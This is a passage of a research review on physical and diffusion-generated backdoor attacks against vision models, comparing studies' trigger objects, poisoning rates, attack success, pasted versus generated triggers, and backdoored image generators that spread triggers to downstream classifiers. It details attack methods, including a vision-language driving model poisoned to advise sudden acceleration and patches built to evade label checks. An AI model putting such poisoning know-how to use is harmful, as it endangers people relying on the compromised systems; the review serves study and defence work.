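Attack success was similarly limited in a recent robot experiment, although it doesn't seem to have used a diffusion model. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a blue cup on the table is meant to make a robot arm put that cup on a plate instead of doing its assigned task. After training with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones, the arm did this in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%). But it completed its ordinary tasks in only 48 of 80 trials without the cup, so many of the attacks probably failed because the arm was unreliable in general. A success rate in the fifties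 is therefore weak evidence that generated training images make a backdoor less effective.

### The four studies side by side

| Study | Real object | Test photographs | What counts as success | Success rate | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, classification | Red flower, harness, nuts, strawberry | 100 per object | Photograph gets the attacker's label | 59–79% | 5–10% |
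| Wang and colleagues, detection | Beach ball, lemon | 100 per object | Nearby object gets the attacker's label | 70–74% | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, faces | Green glasses, bandana | 50 with a trigger, 50 without | Pair of pictures gives a false match | 81–92% | 1% |
| Yang and colleagues, edited images | Tennis ball | 606 | Photograph gets the label "dog", dogs apparently included | 81–82% | 5–10% |
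| Yang and colleagues, edited images | Book | 292 | As for the tennis ball | 66–71% | 5–10% |
| *DiffPhysBA* | Purple shoulder bag | 2,478, with and without the bag | Chosen person is among the ten best matches | 69–94% | 20% |
| Liao and colleagues | Traffic cone | 100 | Lane point is within 20 pixels of the attacker's position | 57% | 10% |

The cone scored lowest on the strictest measure, and the bag scored highest on a lenient measure with the most poisoned data, so the table can't show which pipeline generates the most useful triggers. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Wang and colleagues' study allows the most of these because they tested the same triggers as files, prints and real objects.

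### Does a print predict what the real object will do?

The table compares the print results with the same models' results on files and real objects.

| Task, trigger and model | Poisoning rate | File | Print | Real object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, red flower, ResNet-18 | 5% | 95.7 | 97.6 | 65.0 |
| Dogs, red flower, ResNet-18 | 10% | 98.8 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Food, nuts, ResNet-18 | 5% | 93.9 | 93.3 | 60.0 |
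| Food, nuts, ResNet-18 | 10% | 97.4 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Mislabelled objects, beach ball, YOLOv4 | 10% | 84.8 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Mislabelled objects, lemon, YOLOv4 | 10% | 81.5 | 79.8 | 69.7 |
| Mislabelled objects, beach ball, Faster R-CNN | 10% | 89.1 | 89.4 | 74.5 |
| Mislabelled objects, lemon, Faster R-CNN | 10% | 87.8 | 94.1 | 71.0 |
| Faces, green glasses | 1% | 91.1 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
| Faces, bandana | 1% | 99.0 | 94.5 | 91.6 |

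*Attack success rate in per cent.*

For classification, success on prints is a poor predictor of success with real objects. The red flower set off the backdoor in 41 of 42 prints but in only 65 of 100 photographs of real flowers, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The print test also doesn't show the benefit of poisoning more data. Doubling the poisoning rate raised success by 14 percentage points with real flowers and 11 with real nuts, but the print scores were already too high to rise much.

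For faces, the two tests agree to within about three points, but for detection, agreement depends on the detector. Real lemons and beach balls gave 70 to 75% on both detectors, while their prints gave 73 to 80% on YOLOv4 and 89 to 94% on Faster R-CNN. The tests are closer for YOLOv4 because its prints did worse. On both detectors, the lemon did better than the beach ball in print but worse as a real object, though these differences could be chance.

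Wang and colleagues don't explain these patterns, so the following explanation is conjecture. A printed image still shows a painted flower on a dog from the same collection as the training images. A photograph of a real flower differs from the training images in the flower itself, its size, the light and the dog, and any of these differences could weaken the backdoor.

Two results from *DiffPhysBA* suggest that real objects trigger the backdoor less often partly because the painted objects differ from them. *DiffPhysBA* also trained models on computer-generated pedestrians and tested them on 50 virtual people with a virtual purple bag, which should have removed most of the difference between the training and test scenes. Success still fell from 91% to 56% on Swin and from 97% to 66% on PCB when the bag was a three-dimensional model instead of one painted by a diffusion model. With real bags,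 guidance from a re-identification model raised success on PCB from 58% to 69%, possibly because it made the painted bags more like real ones.

Faces may be an exception because a program aligns and crops every portrait before the model processes it, so glasses always appear in about the same place and at about the same size, whether they are painted or real. Printing also seems to harm face pictures more than a change of people and cameras does, since clean accuracy was about 82% on prints and 94 to 96% on the new photographs. Prints may therefore lose some success because of poor image quality, and real glasses may lose a similar amount because of the domain gap, in which case their success rates agree partly by coincidence.

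A better test would use matched pictures. The researchers could photograph a dog with a real flower, then photograph the dog again without it and have the image editing model add a flower in the same place. Any difference in attack success would then come from whether the flower was real or generated.

### Why a tennis ball transfers better than a book

Yang and colleagues attribute the book's weaker results in real photographs to its varied appearance. A tennis ball looks similar from every side, while even a single book looks different open, closed or seen from the spine.

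Variety matters if the generated books don't have the same mix of appearances as real ones. The attack success rate is an average over those appearances:

attack success rate = Σ p(v) · s(v)

where p(v) is the share of test photographs in which the object has appearance v, and s(v) is how often the backdoor responds to it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the editing model paints 90% of books closed and 10% open. The classifier has many examples of closed books and responds to 95% of them, but it responds to only 40% of open ones. On edited test images, success is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 89.5%. If half the books in the real photographs are open, it drops to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.5%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A trigger with only one appearance has the same average in both tests.

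The models that learned from fully generated pictures fit this account fairly well. At a 10% poisoning rate, the book trigger worked on 97% of generated test images but only 58% of real photographs. Tripling the number of poisoned images raised the rate on real photographs to 84%, perhaps because the classifier had learned from more kinds of book. The same change raised the tennis ball's rate by less than one percentage point. But the rate for real books fell when the poisoning rate reached 50%, which greater variety doesn't explain.

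The evidence that varied shapes and sizes make a weak trigger still comes mainly from one ball and one book. The two objects also differ in where the editing model put them and in how the researchers chose the photographs to edit. Yang and colleagues cite the failed earrings in the 2020 face-recognition study as further evidence, but that study attributed the failure to the earrings' position.

Wang and colleagues' objects don't show the expected pattern either. Strawberries look more alike than nuts, which can be whole, chopped or of several kinds, but at a 5% poisoning rate real strawberries scored only two points higher than real nuts on each network. With 100 photographs per object, the test could easily miss a difference of five or ten points, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

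An attacker can avoid much of the problem by training on one particular object and then carrying it, as in *DiffPhysBA*.

### What the tests leave out

The four studies photographed only 13 kinds of trigger, and the largest set of photographs is of one purple bag. More than 70% of Wang and colleagues' photographs for classification and detection come from one model of phone. Yang and colleagues used eight devices but report a single average, so their results don't show whether the backdoor works better with some cameras than others.

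None of the studies reports success at a series of measured distances, which matters a great deal on a road. An object's width in the picture is roughly

w = f · W / d

where W is its real width, d is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cone 0.4 metres wide covers 40 pixels at 10 metres but only 10 pixels at 40 metres. In Liao and colleagues' digital tests, the mud trigger lost more than half of its success when it shrank by that much. A real cone could therefore fail at a distance and start to work as the car approaches. Separate photographs can't show when that happens or whether the effect lasts from one frame to the next. The wheeled robot in the printed-patch experiment did move towards its trigger, but that trigger was flat.

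Some researchers build changes of distance into the training data. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) photographed a fluorescent-ink trigger at different distances and under different light, then used video interpolation to fill in the conditions between them. Their attack pastes pictures of real ink onto traffic signs instead of using a diffusion model to invent the trigger, so it avoids part of the domain gap.

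The most important omission is how often the backdoors activate by mistake, especially for objects that resemble the trigger. The 2020 face-recognition study tested its backdoors with other accessories, and the newer studies could have run similar tests with limes instead of lemons, or purple coats instead of a purple bag. Liao and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" of 8.2% on a clean dataset, but this seems to describe how often their image-similarity threshold mistakes an ordinary pattern for a trigger, not how often the backdoored model moves a lane by mistake.

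A fifth study, *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, does report false activations. It used an image editing model to add objects such as balloons and footballs to road scenes, and trained a model that gives driving advice. The driving model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time when a pedestrian held a red balloon, and its false activation rate on real-world data was 0.3%.

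The training method probably helps to keep that rate low. For every edited image, the researchers also train on the original scene without the balloon, paired with the model's advice from before the attack. The two pictures differ in little except the balloon, so training strongly pushes the model to react to it rather than to the street or the pedestrian. An attacker who only contributes poisoned data couldn't use this method, because it requires control over the training. A driving model is also unlikely to recommend sudden acceleration in ordinary traffic, so the 0.3% would be stronger evidence that the backdoor responds only to its trigger if the test had included pedestrians with red umbrellas or blue balloons.

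## What do these pipelines add over simpler methods?

Diffusion pipelines save a lot of photography, and generated triggers have beaten pasted ones in the few direct comparisons so far. In tests with real objects, generated triggers led by 17 percentage points for a pair of green glasses and 26 for a purple bag. But the pasted versions in those tests were crude, and better pasting might close much of the gap. The pipelines are more useful to researchers who need test data than to an attacker, whose main problem is getting the pictures into somebody else's training set.

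### How much work do they save?

To poison 5% of ImageNet by hand, someone would have to stage the 65,000 scenes that Yang and colleagues estimated. At two minutes each, this would take one person about 2,170 hours, or 54 forty-hour weeks. An image editing model could do the job in about a week. At the six seconds per picture that Liao and colleagues needed for their lane attack, and with 70% of attempts passing the check, the time on one machine is

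65,000 ÷ 0.7 × 6 seconds ≈ 155 hours

The check adds to this time, which rises quickly for objects that the editing model often fails to insert. A bowl, with an insertion success rate of 24%, would take 19 days, and ice cubes, at 5%, would take 90 days.

Most of the published experiments are much smaller, although one in *DiffPhysBA*, on computer-generated pedestrians, used about 39,900 poisoned pictures. Poisoning 5% of the dog photographs that Wang and colleagues used takes 975 pictures, and poisoning 5% of Yang and colleagues' dataset takes 937. People can photograph that many. Dao, Le and colleagues collected 21,238 pictures of ten volunteers for *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024). The 65,000 figure also assumes that an attack needs a 5% poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues' face attack used 1%, which on ImageNet would be 13,000 pictures.

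For researchers, the pipelines reduce the work of building a training set but not the work of testing. *DiffPhysBA* still needed about 2,500 photographs of volunteers, and it cites the time and effort of collecting them as the reason for testing only one real object. Researchers also still need ethics approval; Wang and colleagues followed a procedure approved by an ethics board when they photographed people in green glasses and bandanas. Searching existing datasets for photographs that already contain a suitable object, as Wenger and colleagues did, takes even less work but restricts the choice of trigger.

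Researchers also need to know whether generated training pictures are a good substitute for real ones. Yang and colleagues argue that they are, because their results agree with earlier work on hand-photographed triggers, which also found that real objects usually work and that objects with a varied appearance work less well. This agreement is rather loose. A defence might catch edited pictures because of some trace the editing model leaves, and so perform better in the laboratory than against real photographs. To rule this out, researchers would have to train one model on real photographs of an object and another on an equal number of generated ones, then compare the two.

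An attacker doesn't need ethics approval or a large test set. The labour these pipelines save matters most to an attacker who wants to poison a large, varied dataset. Someone who wants to fool a single face scanner can take the pictures at home while wearing sunglasses.

### Pasting compared with painting

The simplest alternative to a diffusion model is to cut the object out of one photograph and paste it into others. *DiffPhysBA* compares this with its own method on PCB, one of its six re-identification models, at a poisoning rate of 20%. All three versions put the purple bag in the same place beside the arm.

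| How the bag gets into the training pictures | Attack success with the real bag | Clean accuracy | Distance from the original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted | 43.80% | 95.04% | 0.0159 |
| Diffusion model without guidance | 57.92% | 97.03% | 0.00574 |
| Diffusion model with guidance | 69.40% | 95.16% | 0.00571 |

*The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, and lower means closer.*

If each version was tested on 268 photographs of people with the bag, as the main results suggest, both increases are about three standard errors, so chance in the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain them. However, several photographs of the same volunteer are not independent, and the paper gives only one result per method. Another training run might have changed the gaps by a few points.

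Of the models trained on this dataset, Market-1501, PCB was also the one on which the attack did worst. The attack reached 94% on Swin with the real bag, so pasting may have lost much less there. The comparison shows that diffusion helped on a model where the attack had plenty of room to improve.

The distances in the last column of the table are hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that guidance helps by making the generated bags more realistic. Going from pasting to plain diffusion cut the distance by almost two thirds. Adding guidance cut it by only about half a per cent, yet attack success rose by 11 points. Either this distance doesn't measure the kind of realism that matters, or guidance helps in some other way.

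Wang and colleagues' face experiment has a second comparison. For the pasted version, they photographed the green glasses against a plain background, cut them out and pasted them onto portraits. People then wore the same glasses in the physical test.

| Trigger | File | Print | Real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green glasses, pasted | 91.3 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Green glasses, generated | 91.1 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
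| Chessboard patch | 84.8 | 58.1 | 68.8 |

*Attack success rate in per cent, at a poisoning rate of 1%. For the physical test of the patch, participants had a piece of paper with the pattern stuck to their faces.*

The two kinds of glasses worked equally well on image files, so the model learned both backdoors. In print, the backdoor that used pasted glasses lost 32 points. The print shows the same cut-out that the model saw in training, so a difference between pasted and real glasses can't explain this loss. The model probably depended on the exact colours and edges of one image, which printing changes. The result with real glasses was about as bad as in print, so this dependence could explain most of that failure.

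If so, the generated glasses did better because they varied, and their realism may have mattered less. Without a diffusion model, variety is much easier to get than realism.

### Would better pasting do as well?

Pasting worked in the 2020 face-recognition study by Wenger and colleagues, where people wearing real sunglasses and bandanas set off backdoors learned from pasted ones. Wang and colleagues cite that study for their own pasting procedure, but their pasted glasses did badly. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wenger and colleagues randomly flipped their training pictures, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height, so the sunglasses didn't always appear in the same form. Their main tests also used a poisoning rate of 25%, and their model had to recognise only ten people.

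*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) takes the same idea further. It computes 125 versions of a flat picture of a phoenix, rotated in three dimensions to imitate different viewing angles, and pastes in one at random during training. In photographs of real scenes, the attack succeeded in 21 of 28 cases (75%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 87%), and the model got all nine clean photographs right. The interval covers most of the results for generated triggers. But this attacker puts a small, specially trained network inside the victim's model instead of poisoning data, so the backdoor may have been easier to teach.

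In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) photograph a real mug from several sides. For each poisoned picture, they pick a view at random, resize it and paste it somewhere in the image. They also found that a fixed trigger can do badly on an object detector. In one test, a patch that was always in the same place during training worked 85% of the time in that place, but only 4% of the time on average over a grid of positions covering the whole picture. In another, shrinking a patch from 50 pixels wide to 10 cut its success rate from 87% to under 10%. For the varied mug, they report a 70.81% improvement in the average success rate over positions. These tests insert the trigger into image files, so they don't measure how well a physical mug on a table would work.

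The pasted bag and glasses were therefore weak baselines. A sharp bag on a blurry pedestrian looks wrong, for example, but anyone can blur the bag before pasting it. This doesn't prove that careful pasting would match a diffusion model. The robot experiment with printed floor patches also has a weak baseline, since it compares many generated patches with a single fixed one.

A fairer experiment would compare cut-out and generated objects, each with fixed and with varied appearance, using the same number of poisoned pictures in all four groups. The varied cut-outs would show the bag from several sides and at several sizes, with the colours and sharpness matched to each photograph. If they did as well as the generated bags, the diffusion model would add only convenience. That would still be useful, because an editing model finds a sensible place for a tennis ball on a lawn and paints its shadow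 without anyone having to write a program for it.

### Attacks that leave the labels alone

The generated-object attacks on classifiers are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker mislabels the poisoned images. For example, the pipeline produces a natural-looking image of a cat with a tennis ball, and the attacker labels it "dog". Anyone who checks the labels can catch this, however natural the image looks. Lu and colleagues call clean-label attacks the dominant threat model for this reason.

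Dao and colleagues tried to make a clean-label attack work with everyday objects as triggers. (Their paper is an earlier version of the data-distillation work discussed under filtering.) Suppose an employee wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for the chief executive whenever they wear a certain pair of sunglasses. The attacker poisons correctly labelled pictures of the chief executive, none of which show the sunglasses, by changing the pixels very slightly.

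The most successful of the three methods they tested chooses these changes by comparing two gradients, which are the directions in which training would push the model's weights:

loss = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Here g₁ is the gradient from the altered pictures with their correct label, and g₂ is the gradient from photographs of the employee in sunglasses, labelled as the chief executive. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With made-up gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. A loss near zero means training on the innocent-looking pictures moves the model in almost the same direction as training on the mislabelled ones would.

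This worked well on faces if the changes were large enough. When the researchers altered 5% of the target person's pictures and let each colour value move by up to 16 of its 255 levels, attacks using real sunglasses succeeded 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of people. With a limit of 8 levels, the success rate stayed at 97% for one pair but fell to between 0% and 23% for the other four.

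The attack mostly failed when the trigger was a tennis ball photographed with cats. Even with 10% of the target class altered and the larger limit, only 10% to 36% of these photographs got the attacker's label. Dao and colleagues suggest this is because a ball leaves the cat fully visible, while sunglasses cover features a face-recognition model relies on. Yang and colleagues reached about 80% with a real tennis ball, but they could relabel the pictures.

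Clean-label attacks need far less poisoned data. In a training set with ten equally represented people, 5% of one person's pictures is about 0.5% of the set, compared with 20% for the purple bag. But the attacker has to know the design of the victim's network and have real photographs of the trigger. A diffusion model would save little work here, because the employee only has to photograph themselves.

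The same study shows why false activations matter. For one pair of people, 26% of the photographs with sunglasses got the "attacker's" label before the researchers poisoned anything, probably because the target person's own eyeglasses looked similar. Dao and colleagues collected 8,104 extra pictures to study accidental activations and call them a key limitation of their attack.

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier clean-label attack that needs only examples from the target class, though its trigger is a computed pattern. The paper reports that the attack also works in the physical world, but Dao and colleagues complain that it gives too little detail about the physical test to judge it.

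### What does the attacker have to control?

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | To add mislabelled pictures to the training set | 1% for faces, 5–10% in most other tests |
| Yang and colleagues, edited images | The same | 5–10% |
| *DiffPhysBA* | To add poisoned pictures, and a model that already recognises the people in them | 20% |
| Liao and colleagues | To add poisoned pictures, and a trained model of the victim's design for the best positions | 10% |
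| Dao and colleagues | To alter correctly labelled pictures, photographs of the trigger, and knowledge of the victim's design | 5–10% of one class |
| Liu and colleagues | To run the training | 30–70% |

A poisoning rate of 20% would make the attacker a major supplier of a company's training pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the attacker that *DiffPhysBA* describes, who can get only "a small amount of clean training data". Even 5% is a lot for an anonymous contributor to a large dataset, and the dataset's owner can lower the rate by discarding some of the contributor's pictures or adding clean ones. An attacker who publishes a whole bait dataset, as Yang and colleagues suggest, can set the poisoning rate but has to persuade someone to use the dataset.

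If no object suits every class, the attacker can poison only some classes. This limit matters less to an attacker who wants to fool one camera than to a researcher who wants a general benchmark.

### Will better image editing models change this?

Wang and colleagues expect their attack to improve as editing models do. As evidence, they trained classifiers on pictures from different editing models and tested the classifiers with real objects. InstructPix2Pix edits a picture by following a written instruction. Null-text Inversion, their usual method for dogs and food, works out how the diffusion model could have produced the photograph, then repeats the process with a changed caption, which helps to keep the rest of the picture intact. Null-text Inversion gave higher attack success than InstructPix2Pix, and both did better than conventional patches.

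They call InstructPix2Pix outdated, but both methods appeared at the same conference in 2023. The result shows that the choice of editing model matters, but it is only indirect evidence about progress over time. The weaker method may also have produced fewer usable pictures, which would have lowered the poisoning rate.

Better editing models would still help considerably, by reducing the number of attempts and widening the choice of objects. The average number of attempts per usable picture is 1/s, where s is the insertion success rate. A model that raised the bowl's success rate from 0.24 to 0.9 would cut the average from about 4.2 attempts to 1.1. Nuts already pass 86% of the time, so there is little room for improvement there. The main benefit would be the wider choice of objects. These studies used editing methods from 2023, and many of the objects they rejected are probably easy to insert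 now. Researchers could then test a defence against fifty objects instead of two.

It is less clear that better painting will make real objects set off the backdoor much more often. Part of the domain gap comes from the camera, lighting and scene, which a perfectly painted bag doesn't change. *DiffPhysBA* also found that raising the poisoning rate slightly lowered success with the real bag, although success on image files stayed above 95%. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting to the digital triggers. But Wang and colleagues found that more poisoned images increased real-world success, so the effect may depend on the task or on how varied the generated objects are.

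For an attacker, access probably matters more than how the trigger is made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of getting enough poisoned pictures into the training data of a model that runs behind a camera they can walk up to. If the trigger then works at the camera 70% of the time, the overall chance of success is 1.4%. Using an editing model to raise that 70% to 90% would bring the overall chance to 1.8%, while doubling the chance of access would bring it to 2.8%.

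An attacker who trains the model and then gives it away, as in *DETOUR*, already has most of the access they need. But they can also choose any poisoning rate and vary a pasted mug as much as they like during training, so they have the least need for a diffusion model.

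## Can a diffusion model pass triggers on to models trained on its images?

A diffusion model can pass a trigger on to classifiers trained on its pictures, at least on image files. The effect is often weak when an attacker only poisons the generator's training data, but attack success can exceed 90% when the attacker builds the generator to spread a backdoor.

Suppose a small company wants a classifier for ten kinds of animal but has only a few hundred photographs. It downloads a free text-to-image model, generates thousands of pictures from the animals' names, and trains the classifier on the mixture. An attacker who tampered with the text-to-image model can poison this training set without access to the company's data. The company generates the poisoned images on its own computer and labels them with the words it typed, so nobody has much reason to check them. The attack can also reach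 anyone else who downloads the model.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* assumes an attacker who trains a generator for a specialised task, such as drawing road signs, and uploads it to a model-sharing site. Most earlier attacks required control over the random noise that the generator starts from, which an attacker doesn't have once the model runs on somebody else's computer. *TEMPO-Diffusion* confines the malicious behaviour to the later part of denoising and to one chosen class. The researchers report high attack success in classifiers trained on the generator's images, for two traffic-sign datasets and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

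### More triggers come out than went in

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) poisoned only the training data and left the diffusion training process unchanged. In one experiment, they used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They added a small black-and-white square to some pictures from other classes, such as churches and golf balls, and captioned them as photographs of a garbage truck. The real garbage truck pictures had no square. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the full dataset and had it generate 1,000 pictures of garbage trucks.

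When 10% of the other classes' pictures were poisoned, 54% of the generated pictures showed the wrong subject with a square and 26.1% showed an ordinary garbage truck. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with a square, although the training set contained no such picture. The model seems to have learned to associate the truck and the square separately with the caption, and then combined them.

In total, 73.4% of the pictures contained the trigger. It would be misleading to compare this with the poisoning rate of 10%, because all the poisoned images share one caption. Among training pictures with that caption, the share that contains the trigger is

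p · N_other / (p · N_other + N_target)

where p is the share of the other classes' pictures that the attacker poisons, N_other is the number of pictures in those classes and N_target is the number of real garbage trucks. With ten classes of 1,000 pictures each and p = 10%, this is 900 / (900 + 1,000), or about 47%. The generator therefore raised the share from about 47% to 73%, which Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification.

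| Dataset and poisoning rate | Training pictures with trigger | Generated: right subject, trigger | Generated: wrong subject, trigger | Generated: total with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31 | 16.4 | 33.8 | 50.2 |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47 | 19.4 | 54.0 | 73.4 |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41 | 37.6 | 52.8 | 90.4 |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58 | 24.4 | 69.6 | 94.0 |

*Per cent of pictures with the attacker's chosen caption. The training shares come from the formula, assuming classes of equal size. Caltech15 has 15 classes, and its target class is binoculars.*

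The amplification also grew when the researchers made the caption steer the denoising more strongly. This may be because stronger steering exaggerates whatever distinguishes one caption's images from the others, and the square appears with only one caption.

A defender with a suspicious dataset could train a generator on it and look for patterns that keep coming back, since a mark in three quarters of the generated garbage trucks is easier to notice than one in a tenth of a mixed dataset. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors on the training pictures and on an equal number of generated ones. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was higher on the generated pictures in all 54 comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.001. The largest gain came with a faint Hello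 Kitty picture blended into 1% of the Caltech15 images, where one detector's AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.803.

Checking a dataset this way takes a lot of computation, because each generator took about a day to train on four graphics cards. The detectors also used a classifier trained on the poisoned data, which someone who has only downloaded a generator wouldn't have.

### Accidental inheritance is patchy

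Pan and colleagues also trained classifiers entirely on the generated pictures and tested them with the original triggers.

| Trigger | ImageNette: poisoned data | ImageNette: generated | Caltech15: poisoned data | Caltech15: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white square | 99.4 | 55.6 | 99.8 | 9.6 |
| Faint Hello Kitty | 96.3 | 10.4 | 95.9 | 64.8 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.8 | 3.4 | 99.8 | 52.4 |

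*Attack success rate in per cent for ResNet-50, at a poisoning rate of 5%.*

The backdoor always became weaker, and at a 1% poisoning rate on ImageNette it almost disappeared. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest using a generator as a defence. But clean accuracy dropped by about 5 to 7 points on ImageNette and 10 to 13 on Caltech15 at the 5% rate. They didn't report this test at a 10% poisoning rate, where pictures of the wrong subject are most common and the defence would probably do worse.

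Their explanation is that at low poisoning rates the generator mostly puts the trigger on the right subject, and a garbage truck with a trigger does no harm if it is still labelled "garbage truck". This doesn't fit Caltech15 very well. At 5% poisoning, over half of the pictures generated as "binoculars" showed something else with a trigger on it, apparently the square. A classifier should learn the backdoor easily from such pictures, yet the square worked only 9.6% of the time. Perhaps the generator draws the square slightly wrong, and the classifier learns that version instead of the one in the test. Testing the classifiers with squares cut from generated pictures would show whether this is true.

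### One generator, many classifiers

Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, built a generator to pass triggers on to classifiers trained on its images. Their attack, Eidolon, requires control of the generator because the attacker changes Stable Diffusion's weights before publishing it. After that, the attacker plays no part in generating images or training classifiers.

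The attack trains the model's denoising network to add a patterned patch and its text encoder to misinterpret requests that contain a trigger word. If a user asks for a cat and the request contains the trigger word, the model returns, for example, a dog with the patch, which the user then labels "cat". For the trigger word, the researchers chose either a common misspelling of the class name or a word that is rare in captions of anything else, so that users might type it by chance.

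A dog labelled "cat" is easy to catch with an automatic check, so Al Nahian and colleagues designed the patch to make CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, recognise a cat. While designing it, they also ran it through Stable Diffusion's compression, because the generator otherwise distorts it. BLIP, a different model that answers questions about pictures, then accepted 97% of the poisoned images as cats, compared with 0.5% of those with an ordinary patch. A person would still see a dog with a patch on it, since the patch covers 6% or 11% of the picture.

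After BLIP filtered the images, the ordinary patch reached an attack success rate of 3.4%. This is weak evidence about whether the generator can pass on an ordinary patch, because almost no poisoned images were left to learn from. The result does suggest that a simple label check is a good defence against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

The researchers trained twelve kinds of classifier on generated pictures plus 8% of the real training pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. For CIFAR-10, that meant 4,000 real pictures and 10,000 generated ones, so 29% of the training data was real.

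On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97% to nearly 100% of the time against seven classifiers. On CIFAR-100, its success rates were 95% to 98% for the nine classes it targeted and 69% to 91% across all classes. The attack also reached 91% with Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different design, though the researchers tried only one pair of classes and some pictures were grainy. The generated pictures also raised one classifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 40% to 49%, which would give users a good reason to keep using the generator.

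The attack's success rate was 50% when the trigger word had a 0.5% chance of appearing in a request, 84% at 1%, 94% at 2% and nearly 100% at 5%. This steep rise shows that the classifiers learned from the poisoned images. But a patch designed to look like a cat to one model might also fool a classifier with no backdoor, and the paper's supplement gives no false activation rate for such classifiers.

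Users probably wouldn't type the word often enough. The researchers cite studies that found about 2.5 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words, but those include all mistakes, and the attack needs particular misspellings of one word. Anyone who wants 10,000 pictures will have a program write the requests, and programs rarely misspell "cat". An unusual but correctly spelled word is more plausible, especially if a language model writes varied captions. The experiments insert the words at a fixed rate, so they don't measure how often the words would appear in real use.

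A defence that purifies each test picture with a clean diffusion model cut attack success on one classifier from 99.8% to 18.7%. It also cut clean accuracy from 86% to 53%, which is too large a loss for most uses.

### Faint triggers with correct labels

Lu and colleagues kept the labels correct. Their attacker adds a faint pattern to pictures of a single class and trains or fine-tunes the generator on them, so the pictures it generates of that class tend to carry the pattern. The researchers then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures.

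| Trigger | Poisoned directly | Through the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Broad stripes (SIG) | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Fine computed pattern (Narcissus) | 98.8 | 63.3 |
| Fine pattern that varies by picture (COMBAT) | 97.7 | 75.0 |

*Attack success rate in per cent on CIFAR-10, with the trigger on every picture of the chosen class in the generator's training data.*

The stripes passed through intact, but the finer patterns lost 23 to 36 points. Lu and colleagues explain that denoising tends to produce smooth pictures and handles fine patterns as noise, which adds to the loss from compression. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on COMBAT's pattern without further changes, attack success on a ten-class subset of ImageNet was 2.5%. They raised this to 46.5% by redesigning the pattern to survive blur and adding terms to the training loss that stop the generator from smoothing it away.

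*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* takes another route and leaves the generator's weights alone. Its attacker controls the generation step, as a company that sells generated training data might. The attacker also needs the customer's original pictures and a classifier similar to the one the customer will train. The trigger, added partway through denoising, is a small change to the compressed picture z:

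z′ = (1 + w) · z + b

The numbers w and b are the same for every poisoned image, and a limit on the size of the change keeps it invisible.

They poisoned 20% of one class in six small datasets. Attack success averaged 72%, ranging from 40% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98% on a sample of CIFAR-10. When the customer's classifier had a different design from the attacker's, success was between 50% and 98%. In a test with 20 people, participants picked the poisoned image out of five about a fifth of the time, which is what guessing would give. Purifying the training images with a diffusion model lowered success by only 16 to 21 percentage points.

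The paper compares this average with 25% for the best older method, but the older methods had mostly failed even without generated pictures. COMBAT, which reached 97.7% in Lu and colleagues' direct test on CIFAR-10, scored 10.8% here on ordinary photographs, probably because there were only 100 per class and the attacker poisoned a smaller share of them.

The researchers think generated pictures make these older attacks even weaker because a clean classifier recognises a picture with a trigger more confidently if the picture is generated rather than real. A new classifier then has less need to learn the trigger. On a pet dataset, however, this confidence was 0.29 for real pictures and 0.30 for generated ones, while COMBAT's success rate fell from 18% to 4%. Such a small difference in confidence can hardly explain that drop.

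A bigger gap is that the researchers don't report a false activation rate. They tune the trigger until a classifier that never saw a poisoned image gives the attacker's label, so a customer's clean classifier might make the same mistake. Some of the 72% may therefore come from triggers that would fool a clean classifier too, rather than from a backdoor. Testing the same altered images on a clean classifier would show how much.

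### Would these triggers survive printing?

Faint triggers should mostly fail in print, for much the same reason that fine patterns fail to pass through a generator. Blur from the printer and camera shrinks a regular pattern by a factor of about

exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

where σ is the width of the blur and P is the distance over which the pattern repeats, both in pixels. Take a pattern that changes each colour value by 10 of its 255 levels, and a blur of one pixel. If the pattern repeats every 2 pixels, 0.07 levels remain, which disappears when the camera rounds to whole numbers. At 4 pixels, 2.9 levels remain, and at 40 pixels, 9.9. Even a broad pattern then has to compete with glare and colour shifts, which can easily exceed 10 levels.

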